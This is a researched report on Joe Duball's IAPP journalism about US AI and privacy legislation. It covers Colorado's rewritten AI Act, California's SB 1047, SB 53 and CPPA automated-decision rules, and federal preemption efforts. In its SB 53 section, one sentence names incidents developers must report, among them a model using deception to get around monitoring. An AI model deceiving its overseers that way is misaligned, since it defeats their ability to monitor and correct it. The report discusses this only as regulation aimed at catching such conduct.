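# Joe Duball's IAPP reporting on US state and federal AI legislation

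## Who is Joe Duball, and whom is the reporting for?

Joe Duball is the news editor of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership association for people who work in data protection and AI governance. Duball reports on technology bills in US state legislatures, rules written by state agencies, and efforts in Congress to replace many state laws with one national law. Until 2023 this reporting was almost entirely about privacy law, but a growing share has since been about AI.

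Congress has passed neither a general privacy law nor a general AI law. About twenty states have passed comprehensive privacy laws, which give consumers rights over their personal data across most industries, typically to see it, delete it and stop its sale. Each state writes its own version, so a company with customers across the country faces a set of differing state laws that people in the field call a patchwork. Congress can end a patchwork through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Depending on its wording, a federal statute may bar states from regulating the subject at all, or it may set a minimum and let them require more.

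Another recurring term in Duball's stories is automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which is software that processes personal data to make decisions about people or help make them, such as a program that ranks job applicants or scores prospective tenants. Each law sets its own definition, and it can matter a good deal whether that definition covers programs that only advise a person.

According to the IAPP's *Joseph Duball* page, Duball spent six years as a newspaper sports journalist, three of them at the *New Hampshire Union Leader* and others at publications in Massachusetts, Maine and Oregon, before joining the IAPP as a staff writer. By April 2020 Duball was compiling the IAPP's weekly roundups of privacy news from around the world.

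Duball quickly gained a reputation for covering state privacy legislation closely. In August 2021, the introduction to an episode of *Legislating Data Privacy Series* (2021), an interview series from the US law firm Husch Blackwell, credited Duball with covering such legislation more than anyone else that year, down to committee hearings and floor debates. The introduction was promoting the interview, and David Stauss, a partner at the firm, appears as an expert in Duball's later reporting. But Duball's headlines from the first half of 2021 support the description. They report individual committee votes in Virginia, North Dakota and Florida, at a stage when most bills die and few reporters are watching.

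### The association and its readers

The IAPP was founded in 2000 and is based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Grant Thornton's 2020 background sheet, *IAPP (The International Association of Privacy Professionals)*, lists more than 45,000 members in 100 countries and describes a mission confined to the privacy profession. By December 2025 the IAPP had more than 90,000 members in 155 countries, and its mission had expanded to include "artificial intelligence governance and digital responsibility". Duball's coverage widened in the same direction over the same period.

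Most of these readers work with the law as part of their job. The IAPP describes the holders of its privacy certifications as people who handle data protection, auditing, information security, legal compliance and risk management for their employers. It offers three certifications in privacy and one in AI governance, along with training and conferences. The news pages are part of the same service, and several of Duball's articles end with a notice that they qualify for continuing professional education credits, which certified readers can count towards their training.

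The IAPP calls itself "policy neutral", which its 2020 background sheet explains as not advocating or lobbying for any policy position on privacy. This applies to the association's own conduct, and people who write for it are free to have opinions. Because the IAPP trains and certifies compliance staff, it has an obvious interest in laws being passed, whichever party writes them. That does not show that any particular article is biased, but it probably helps explain why Duball's stories spend more space on how a company would comply with a law than on whether the law is a good idea.

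### News, analysis and opinion

The IAPP's website carries both news reports and signed commentary, which readers can easily confuse. Duball's stories on legislation are news. They carry a reporter's byline and no label, and they attribute most judgments to people Duball has interviewed or quoted. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan of the association's policy staff, is labeled "Analysis". It is marked for members and sorts the year's bills into themes. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the IAPP's Washington office, also writes a column, *A view from DC*, which is labeled "Opinion". It refers to the White House's "goals for unfettered AI development", a phrase that a news report would have had to attribute to someone. An editor's note above the column repeats that the IAPP is policy neutral and explains that it publishes such pieces so that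 members hear a broad spectrum of views.

Outside professionals write some of the IAPP's commentary. The IAPP invites them to pitch "thought leadership" articles of 1,200 to 1,600 words and doesn't accept promotional copy. It checks the facts, and its editorial director makes the final decision.

Duball's reporting is not entirely separate from opinion. The IAPP used to publish original reporting in *The Privacy Advisor*, legislative news in *Privacy Tracker* and opinion in a blog called *Privacy Perspectives*. Nearly all of Duball's work ran in the first two, but two pieces from 2023, both under the heading "State privacy dispatch", ran in the opinion blog. The news stories also contain Duball's own judgments. For example, Duball called Maryland's privacy bill one of the toughest in the country without attributing the description to a source. Such judgments are normal in trade journalism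 and often right, but they should be distinguished from what interviewees said and from any position of the association.

### What a compliance reader looks for

A compliance officer reading about a state privacy bill needs to know whether the law would apply to the company, who would enforce it and how harshly, when it would take effect, and whether the text is likely to change before then. A general newspaper might instead cover the bill as a contest between consumer groups and technology companies. Two of Duball's privacy stories show how fully the reporting meets the compliance officer's needs: *Indiana poised to add to US state privacy law patchwork* (April 2023) and *Maryland adds new dimensions to US comprehensive state privacy law patchwork* (April 2024).

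| | Indiana bill, 2023 | Maryland bill, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organisations handling data on 100,000 consumers, or earning half their revenue from selling data on more than 25,000 | Businesses handling data on more than 35,000 consumers, or earning 20% of revenue from selling data on more than 10,000 |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 October 2025 |
| Enforcement | The attorney general, after giving a company 30 days to fix the problem | The attorney general, who can choose whether to allow 60 days for a fix; that option ends in 2027 |
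| What could still shift | Two legislative sessions fall before the effective date | Lawyers doubt what "should have known" a user's age requires, and suspect a drafting error on browser opt-out signals |

A "cure period" is the time a business has to correct a violation without being penalized, so it matters a great deal to companies. In Indiana, the bill's sponsor originally wanted the cure period to expire after two years. Duball reported that the state House removed the expiry, a detail that interests people budgeting for compliance far more than the general public.

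Duball's choice of sources also reflects his readership. For Indiana, he interviewed a law-firm partner and a policy lawyer at a trade group for app developers, and quoted the bill's sponsor from a committee hearing. The Maryland story includes another law-firm partner, the head of a privacy-compliance software company, and the deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that wanted a stricter law. In both stories, other people mostly speak for consumers.

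Duball applied the same checklist to AI. When Colorado's legislature rewrote its AI law in May 2026, Duball gave the new effective date in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*, noted that lawmakers would not meet again before then, and pointed out that the law's reach would depend on a phrase the attorney general had yet to define.

### A beat built on privacy bills

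The IAPP's list of Duball's contributions has more than 200 entries, dated from spring 2020 to spring 2024. Many are the routine work of a small newsroom, such as weekly roundups, job-change notices, interviews with volunteers and reports on rulings from European regulators. The list also includes a long series on state privacy bills, including several that failed, in Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah, Iowa, Indiana, Montana, Tennessee, Texas, New Jersey, New Hampshire, Kentucky, Maryland and other states.

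Duball also covered the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which writes and enforces rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act, almost from its creation. The stories follow the appointment of its board in early 2021, the choice of its first executive director that autumn, its delayed regulations, the court fight over when it could enforce them, and its first enforcement advisory in 2024. Another group of stories tracks federal privacy bills. Four headlines from 2022 and 2023 contain the word "preemption", all of them about privacy, so Duball had been reporting on the conflict between Congress and the states for some time before anyone proposed overriding state AI laws.

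"Patchwork" has a similar history. It appears in the headlines of both the Indiana and the Maryland stories, where it describes the state of the law. The people quoted often use it as a complaint. Caleb Williamson, the trade-group lawyer in the Indiana story, spoke of the "hidden toll of a state patchwork" on small firms that suddenly find themselves covered. Yet Brian McGinnis, the law-firm partner in the same story, was relieved, because Indiana had borrowed Virginia's model and companies already knew how to follow it. The burden of a patchwork depends on how much the state laws differ, and the number of states with a law is a poor measure of that.

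Only five headlines in the list mention AI, one from around the turn of 2022 and four from 2023. None is about a state AI bill; all five cover federal activity, including the Federal Trade Commission, Senate hearings and a Senate leader's plan for regulation.

### How privacy reporting became AI reporting

The step from privacy to AI was shorter than the headlines suggest, because the privacy statutes already regulated a good part of what the AI bills would cover. Many of them cover profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate people or predict their behaviour. Some let consumers opt out of profiling that leads to a consequential decision, one with a large effect on a person's life, such as one about a job, a home, a loan or health care. A paper by CIPL (2024), a privacy think tank, treats the profiling rules in comprehensive privacy laws and the states' first AI rules as a single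 body of requirements. Steve Britt, a lawyer at Parker Poe, goes further and reads most of the twenty-odd state privacy laws as giving authority over AI algorithms.

Duball's 2023 story on Indiana's privacy bill says consumers could opt out of targeted advertising and data sales. In Morrison Foerster's *Indiana, Montana and Tennessee Set To Expand US Privacy Patchwork*, Kristen Mathews, a lawyer at the firm, adds an opt-out that Duball left out: consumers could also tell a business not to use their data for "important automated decisions". The omission is understandable in a short article about a bill that mostly copied earlier ones, but it suggests that as late as spring 2023 even a specialist reporter did not consider the part of privacy law closest to AI newsworthy.

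In June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Duball asked whether it would also block privacy laws in the IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. Steve Elkins, the legislator who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, thought the moratorium would probably block its profiling provisions, although they never mention "artificial intelligence". He said that the methods companies use to profile consumers range from ordinary regression, a standard statistical technique, to neural networks, and that no judge or jury could find the point on that continuum where AI begins. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, expected the privacy laws to survive, partly because so many states had them and partly because most companies could already comply. Elkins has the stronger argument on the definition, since a law about automated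 predictions still applies when a neural network makes the prediction. Walke's argument was more about whether anyone would bother to challenge the privacy laws.

The new AI bills targeted much the same conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, found in a report on state legislation that the most common approach was to regulate AI tools used in consequential decisions. Legal experts at a New York conference described such bills as lawmakers' follow-up to their own privacy laws, according to Privacy Daily's *AI 'Not The Wild West' But Regulatory Uncertainty Reigns, Say Lawyers* (2025). Many of the same people were also involved. Stauss, who explained Maryland's privacy bill to Duball in 2024, explained Colorado's AI amendments in 2026, by then at a different firm.

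The IAPP's list stops in spring 2024, so it misses most of Duball's work on AI law. Only the bylines on individual articles identify the later work. Besides the moratorium and Colorado stories, two articles are central. *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes*, from autumn 2024, covers the governor's decisions on AI and privacy bills, along with the CPPA's draft ADMT rules. *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, from November 2025, covers a leaked White House order against state AI laws. Other IAPP reporters also cover AI legislation. Caitlin Andrews wrote *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, on the House vote of May 2025, and Alex LaCasse covered the signing of the Texas AI law.

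## What did Duball report about the Colorado AI Act and other states' AI bills?

In 2024 Colorado passed the first state law to regulate AI across industries. After two years of argument, the state replaced the law before any of it took effect. Duball's main article on the subject, *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*, appeared in May 2026, in the few days between the legislature passing the replacement and the governor signing it.

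### The law Colorado passed in 2024

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, roughly those that companies use in consequential decisions. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as treating people less favorably because of a protected characteristic such as race. Deployers also had to run a risk management program, with standing procedures for finding and reducing such discrimination, and complete impact assessments, which are written evaluations of how a system might affect the people it is used to evaluate. Companies that found discrimination had to tell the attorney general, and people could appeal unfavorable decisions.

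*Colorado's AI Reset* (Priebe and Riley, 2026) traces this design to the European Union's AI Act. Most of the required work came before any harm occurred, since a company had to look for bias even if no one had complained.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act but criticized its "complex compliance regime" and asked the legislature to revise it. A bill to revise it failed in the 2025 regular session. In *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, the lawyer David Stauss told Andrews that the bill failed partly because developers and deployers could not agree on who should be responsible for a model after its release. Polis called a special session for August 2025, but lawmakers again failed to agree on the substance and only delayed the effective date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

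Polis then appointed a working group, which spent about six months on a new framework and published it in March 2026. He signed the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on 14 May, two weeks after it was introduced and about six weeks before the old act was due to start. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What Duball said was removed and added

Duball reported that the bill dropped the duty of care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments. Stauss told Duball that it also dropped the references to algorithmic discrimination, the notices to the attorney general, and the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

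Disclosures replace them. Developers must tell deployers what their software is for, which uses would be harmful, what categories of data it was trained on and how to oversee it. People who receive an adverse decision can see and correct their data and obtain a "meaningful human review". Stauss called these "limited rights in narrow circumstances".

The article leaves out two points that a compliance officer would want. The old act exempted businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees. Priebe and Riley point out that the new one does not, so some small firms gain obligations under a law that lawmakers meant to make less burdensome. Duball also doesn't mention the cure period, which the earlier privacy stories regularly covered. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation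 that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated, but this requirement ends in 2030.

### A rejected job applicant under each law

Suppose a woman in Denver applies for a job at a company with 200 employees. Software scores every application, the recruiter interviews the thirty highest scorers, and she is not among them.

Under the 2024 act, most of the company's duties would have arisen before she applied. It would have needed to run a risk management program, complete an impact assessment of the scoring software, and take reasonable care that the software did not disfavor applicants by race, sex or age. She could have appealed the rejection.

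Under the new act, the company must tell applicants that it uses the software, and a prominent notice linked from the application page is enough. Once it rejects her, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. If the software used the wrong dates for her last job, she can have them corrected, but she has no right to a corrected score. She can also ask for a human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the result, and must consider the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the software. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so she cannot sue under it if the company ignores these requirements.

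These rights help most when the software has made a mistake about her in particular, and much less when it marks down a whole group, because a single rejection doesn't reveal a pattern. James Coleman, the president of the state Senate, said in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that he applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied for the same job two weeks later as James and got it. Few applicants can run that experiment, but an impact assessment could have looked for the pattern across hundreds of applications. The new act no longer requires one. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to the employer, but someone has to find evidence of discrimination before they can be enforced.

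### The phrase that decides the law's reach

The applicant has these rights only if the software "materially influences" the decision. Stauss told Duball that the attorney general's rules on this phrase would be "significant in determining the law's eventual scope", and he has since turned out to be right.

Duball's wording suggests that the attorney general had to define the phrase, because the quotation follows a sentence about "mandatory" rulemaking. But the statute already defines it, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes the power to clarify it as permissive. The mandatory rules concern consumer rights and the explanations that follow an adverse decision. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, chose to address the phrase because many commenters asked him to.

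Under the statute, software materially influences a decision if its output affects the outcome and is more than a "de minimis", or trivial, factor. In August 2026 the department proposed two ways to read "de minimis":

- Standard 1 would exempt an output only if its effect was trifling or incidental. A company could not escape by showing that other factors mattered more.
- Standard 2 would exempt an output that was not a "substantial factor", which might be the case if independent information played a significantly larger role.

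Both versions presume that software materially influenced a decision if it scored or ranked the person, the decision-maker saw the result or received only the candidates the software let through, and the decision matched the result. The presumption holds unless the company shows otherwise. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) therefore advises employers to expect the law to cover any tool that ranks or scores people.

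The Denver applicant would very likely be covered under either standard, since the recruiter never opened her file. But suppose the recruiter had read every application carefully and used the scores only to settle close calls. Standard 1 would probably still cover her, because settling a close call is not trivial. Under Standard 2, the company could argue that the recruiter's reading played a much larger role than the scores, and if it won, it would not owe her an explanation or a review.

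The department's revised draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, but objected to the presumption. Crenshaw argued that it would apply to a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software, simply because the two agreed. The presumption alone would have that effect, but the company can rebut it by showing that the reviewer examined other substantial information.

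Consumer groups worry about this loophole. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) testified at the public hearing on 26 October, and EPIC and two allied groups argued in written comments that deployers could use parts of the draft to evade responsibility. Their concern has some merit because Standard 2 rewards a company for documenting that a person looked at other evidence, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether the review was real or only well documented.

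Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups at the same hearing asked for more time to comply. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. So far the department has offered only a statement that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The attorney general must adopt the mandatory rules before 1 January 2027, and as of early December there was no public sign of a final version.

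### Why the law changed, and who explains it

Duball's own explanation, under the subheading "Changing tides", is that the rewrite responded to stakeholders' concerns about implementation and was also due in part to "pro-innovation sentiments sweeping the U.S." Duball writes that Colorado passed the original act when governments around the world were seeking firm safety measures, and that the mood later shifted towards letting the technology develop and addressing safety only where necessary.

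The timing supports the point about implementation better than the point about mood. Stauss told Andrews in 2025 that critics had mainly called the original bill too friendly to business, but that startups and venture capitalists turned against it almost as soon as it passed. That was in 2024, under the Biden administration, and Polis was already asking for changes. The change in national mood probably strengthened an existing campaign.

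Priebe and Riley similarly see business pressure and the governor's working group as the main causes of the changes, and think federal pressure mostly affected the speed. They also note that a December 2025 White House executive order had criticized Colorado's act by name, and that the provisions it criticized match the ones the legislature removed. The match could mean that federal pressure shaped the content too, but it isn't conclusive because businesses wanted the same provisions removed.

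Duball quotes four people:

- a spokesperson for Polis, who called the bill "a nation-leading model";
- Stauss, who explained the legal changes;
- state Senator Robert Rodriguez, the sponsor of both laws, in remarks to Colorado Public Radio;
- Brittany Morris Saunders, the head of the Colorado Technology Association, who called the bill "a compromise".

Three of the four speak for people who helped produce the bill, counting Morris Saunders, who sat on the governor's working group. The only complaint comes from Rodriguez, who was "not happy" at having "whittled" the bill down but thought general unhappiness might be a sign that the deal was fair. The spokesperson lists consumers among those who collaborated on the bill, but the article quotes no consumer group that could confirm or dispute this.

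EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), published on the day of the signing, contains the missing objection. It calls the deleted duties "important safety and testing requirements" and notes that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such software and gives individuals no right to sue. Duball already knew of EPIC, having interviewed the group about Maryland's privacy bill two years earlier.

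The IAPP had reported such views before. In August 2025, Andrews quoted a joint brief from consumer and labor groups that accused technology companies of moving the goalposts and warned against any delay. In the same story, Stauss expected those groups to accept an easier duty of care as part of a compromise. The legislature went further and abolished the duty. Duball's article does not report that these groups had fought the change for a year.

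### The lawsuit and the halt to enforcement

Duball devotes one sentence to a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026, arguing that the 2024 act violated the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and the guarantees of due process and equal protection. It objected in particular to the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which exempted differential treatment meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

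The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. The department argued in its complaint that a company facing liability for unequal results will adjust its software by demographic group, and that the state was therefore in effect pressing companies to discriminate.

Three days later, a magistrate judge granted all the parties' request to halt enforcement. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Weiser may not even open an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The halt also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189.

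Duball's article omits the halt, although Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) had reported it about two weeks before the signing. This is the article's most serious gap for readers planning their compliance. They would conclude that the state could penalize violations from 1 January 2027, although the order points to a later date.

How much later depends on when xAI must file. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline at 11 June 2026, counting 28 days from the signing of the new law. The more natural reading of the order is that the 28 days begin when the attorney general finally adopts the rules. The docket fits this reading, since as of mid-November it showed no request from xAI and no complaint from the court about a missed deadline. If Weiser adopts the rules in late December, xAI would have until late January to file, and the protected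 period would last until two weeks after the ruling. In a 20 November column, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the compliance date. That is compatible with later enforcement, because companies can have a legal duty before the state can enforce it.

EPIC notes that the rewrite removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which could make some or all of its claims moot, though the order allows xAI to amend its complaint.

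Duball wrote that it was unclear how the Trump administration would receive the new law. In July, Sequeira (2026) gave a partial answer in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reporting on a federal proposal that still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination two months after the ban's repeal.

### Texas and Connecticut

Duball's reporting on state AI laws centers on Colorado and California. Alex LaCasse's IAPP report on the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, describes a very different approach from Colorado's. Texas bans building AI for certain purposes, such as manipulating people's behavior, discriminating, or producing deepfakes that exploit children. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, told LaCasse that each prohibition on private companies includes an element of intent,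 and that many of the law's other requirements apply only to government agencies.

If the Denver applicant had applied in Texas, the law there would apply only if her employer had meant to discriminate. The ban probably wouldn't cover software that marked down older applicants without anyone intending it. When LaCasse wrote, the Texas law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, one month before Colorado's. Colorado's delays have since widened the gap to a year.

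Connecticut took longer to pass a law. Andrews noted that an effort there similar to Colorado's had failed. By 2026 the state had enacted the CART Act, which began to apply on 1 October, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The act requires employers that give official notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved. Colorado's act has no such requirement, so an employer with staff in both states can't rely on a single compliance plan.

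## How did Duball cover California's AI bills and automated-decision rules?

California's legislature has written safety rules for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. Separately, the CPPA has written rules under the state's privacy law for businesses that use software to make decisions about people. Duball's autumn 2024 article for the IAPP, *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes*, covers both efforts, neither of which had yet produced a binding rule.

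### Newsom's decisions in September 2024

Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the year's bills. The best known was SB 1047, an AI safety bill by state Senator Scott Wiener, which Newsom vetoed on 29 September. Duball wrote that the bill could have set the standard for other states and Congress.

The article briefly describes the bill, which would have required developers to screen and audit their models for cybersecurity and infrastructure risks and allowed the attorney general to sue if a company's AI caused mass harm. Andrews had given more detail a few weeks earlier in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. The bill would have applied to companies that spent $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one. These companies would also have had to check whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.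 According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have needed a safety protocol before training began and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

Duball quotes at length Newsom's objections that SB 1047 did not account for whether a company deployed its system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Duball omits Newsom's statement in the veto message that he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, which was the best clue that another bill would follow. Wiener called the veto "a missed opportunity" and said that voluntary commitments from AI companies are unenforceable.

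Duball's summary of Anthropic's position is doubtful because it makes a lukewarm supporter of the bill sound more like an opponent. He writes that the company came to support parts of the bill but "ultimately argued the bill's core objectives would cut into AI innovation". The only evidence he gives is a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who called the bill "a promising first step" and promised to look for a consensus the next year. In the quoted lines, Clark doesn't say that the bill would hurt innovation. Andrews reported that Anthropic had told Newsom in August that the amended bill's compliance burden was probably "feasible" for companies like itself.

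Newsom signed AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to document their training data. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems created since the start of 2022. Duball predicted, without attributing the view to a source, that the law would "assuredly" change AI governance. The article omits SB 942, a law on labeling AI-generated content that Andrews had called perhaps the year's second most contentious AI bill.

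Three other decisions concerned the CCPA:

- Newsom signed SB 1223, which adds neural data, meaning information from a person's nervous system, to the law's list of sensitive information.
- He vetoed AB 3048, which would have required web browsers to offer a signal telling every site not to use a person's data for targeted advertising.
- He vetoed AB 1949, which would have extended the law's protections for minors to everyone under 18, because he feared unexpected effects on businesses and children. Duball gives the existing cutoff as under 17, but the statute sets it at under 16.

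The article quotes people only from public statements and, in one case, from *The New York Times*. Duball usually interviews a lawyer who can explain what a new law requires, but this article has no such interview. It also doesn't quote any of SB 1047's corporate opponents, which included Meta and OpenAI. The reason may be that the governor had made several of these decisions only days before.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

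After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and its report became the basis for much of Wiener's next bill, SB 53. The bill passed the Senate 37–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would also have limited what developers could release, while SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose their safety practices.

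A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must write, implement and publish a framework for managing the risks of its models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks it finds in its internal use of them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office, such as losing control of a model or a model using deception to get around monitoring. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and violations carry penalties of up to $1 million. Incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether a company followed its published framework when something went wrong.

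Andrews wrote the IAPP's main report on the signing, *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. It says the law applies to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, which is slightly too narrow. The bill's official digest, reproduced by CalMatters, limits the risk summaries to large developers but provides for incident reports from frontier developers in general. Lawyer Lily Li told Andrews that the disclosures could also lead to lawsuits, because consumers could use them as evidence that a company had deceived the public.

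Duball does not appear to have written a separate article on SB 53. He mentioned it only briefly in November 2025, as one of the laws criticized in a leaked White House order. Botero wrote the IAPP's end-of-session review for 2025. *California 2025 legislative wrap-up* counted at least 33 bills on privacy and AI, of which 16 passed and Newsom signed 11.

In Duball's 2024 article, Clark promised to work towards a consensus, and in line with that, Anthropic later publicly backed SB 53. Duball also expected California to influence other states, and it did, although through SB 53, the milder bill. In a December 2026 opinion column, Zweifel-Keegan describes New York's and Illinois' frontier laws as copies of SB 53.

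Newsom's stated reason for the veto has held up less well. SB 53 still selects companies by the size of their models and revenue, and its criteria give no more weight than SB 1047's did to whether a system handles sensitive data or critical decisions. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about how the bill determined which companies had to meet them.

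### Why the CPPA's rules were stuck

The CPPA had been trying to regulate AI by its use, the approach Newsom's veto message recommended. Duball reported in autumn 2024 that the agency's draft ADMT rules had been "stuck in the prerulemaking stage" for months. At that stage, the board can debate drafts but has not yet opened the formal public comment process that leads to binding rules. Duball wrote that board members were also considering whether to leave the subject to the legislature.

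Andrews's reports show how the deadlock developed. In March 2024 the board split 3–2 over moving the drafts forward, according to IAPP's *After contentious meeting, CPPA moves AI rules forward*. Board member Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the ballot initiative that created the agency, complained that practically every business covered by the CCPA would have to conduct a risk assessment. Another member, Vinhcent Le, replied that many of the organizations calling the rules too broad had a vested interest in saying so.

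In IAPP's *Questions of scope, impact delay CPPA formal ADMT rulemaking*, the most forceful argument for waiting came from someone outside the board, Robert Hertzberg, a former state Assembly speaker who helped pass the CCPA. He accused the agency of trying to "jump over an entire mechanism of government".

The board voted 4–1 in November 2024 to begin the formal process, with Mactaggart opposed. Andrews wrote IAPP's *CPPA to initiate formal ADMT rulemaking process*, and a note says Duball contributed. It is the only known IAPP story on the rules between Duball's 2024 and 2025 articles that credits him. In it, the board's chair, Jennifer Urban, responds to Hertzberg's argument by saying that the CCPA requires the agency to write these rules and that a business group had already sued it for being late with others. The agency had no authority to hand its legal duty back to lawmakers, even if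 Hertzberg's proposal was sensible policy.

In the same story, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports gave a good example of what the rules were for, a hiring tool that judged applicants partly by whether a bookshelf was visible behind them in a video interview.

### What the board cut

The formal process drew more than 1,664 pages of written comments. At the April 2025 meeting, Mactaggart warned that the agency would be "sued repeatedly and by many parties" if it passed the draft, according to IAPP's *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules*. Urban thought such talk itself invited lawsuits. The board then narrowed the rules considerably in April and May.

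| | Earlier drafts | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as ADMT | Software that makes a decision, carries one out or substantially helps a person make one | Only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Behavioral advertising | Covered | Not covered |
| The term "artificial intelligence" | Included | Removed |
| Data in a risk assessment | Explain how the company ensures the data's quality | Identify and document the data |

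The board did concede something to Hertzberg's side. LaCasse reported in *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT, cybersecurity audit* that members removed the term "artificial intelligence" to leave the legislature room for a comprehensive law like Colorado's. They also modeled the risk assessments on Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado has since abolished its own assessments.

People on both sides agree that businesses gained from the changes. Urban said in May that the agency had "cut to the bone" of what the statute requires. EPIC (2025) blamed "intense lobbying from Big Tech companies and others". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology industry group, wrote in Project DISCO's *Lessons Learned from California’s Privacy Rulemaking* that the final rules had adopted many of its suggestions. Some business groups still wanted further changes. TechNet, another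 industry group, argued that a privacy agency should not regulate automation broadly.

The board approved the final version 5–0 on 24 July 2025, with Mactaggart in favor. IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports the agency's estimate that the whole package, which also includes cybersecurity audits, would cost businesses $4.8 billion over ten years and bring $282 billion in benefits. Most of those benefits would come from an expected fall in crime due to the audits and risk assessments, so the estimate is little help in judging whether rights over automated decisions are worth the cost.

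California's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations, completed the process in September, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The package took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for automated decision-making technology (ADMT), according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025). Colorado's new law also starts on 1 January 2027.

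### What the final rules give a job applicant

The rules apply to "significant decisions", which are much the same as Colorado's "consequential decisions". Suppose the rejected applicant from Denver had applied in California instead, to a company large enough for the CCPA to cover.

Because the recruiter never opened her file, the software in effect made the decision. From 2027, the company would have to tell her about the software before using it, let her opt out, and give her information about its use if she asked. The opt-out has exceptions, including one for some companies that let people appeal to a human. The trade publication PYMNTS notes that buying the software from a vendor doesn't excuse the company.

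Now suppose the recruiter read every application and used the scores only to settle close calls. The rules do not treat software as replacing a human if the reviewer knows how to interpret its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. If the recruiter met all three conditions, the applicant would have none of the three rights. The case would be more open to argument under Colorado's draft rules, because the outcome there depends on how much the score mattered as well as what the recruiter did.

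California is also stricter about risk assessments. A company must conduct one before using ADMT for a significant decision, and also when it uses automated processing to infer things about job applicants. The second requirement could apply even when a recruiter makes every decision. Colorado's new law has no equivalent.

In his November 2025 article on the leaked White House order, Duball wrote that the CPPA had "recently finalized rules to clarify the ADMT requirements". "Clarify" is too weak a word, because the rules created nearly all of the duties that companies now face. Zweifel-Keegan describes the CCPA's earlier text on the subject as essentially a placeholder. Duball also doesn't mention the narrowing or the 2027 deadline. Those omissions are understandable in a story about federal preemption, but someone who read only his reporting wouldn't learn what had changed between the stalled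 draft and the final rules.

### Which subject gets more of Duball's attention

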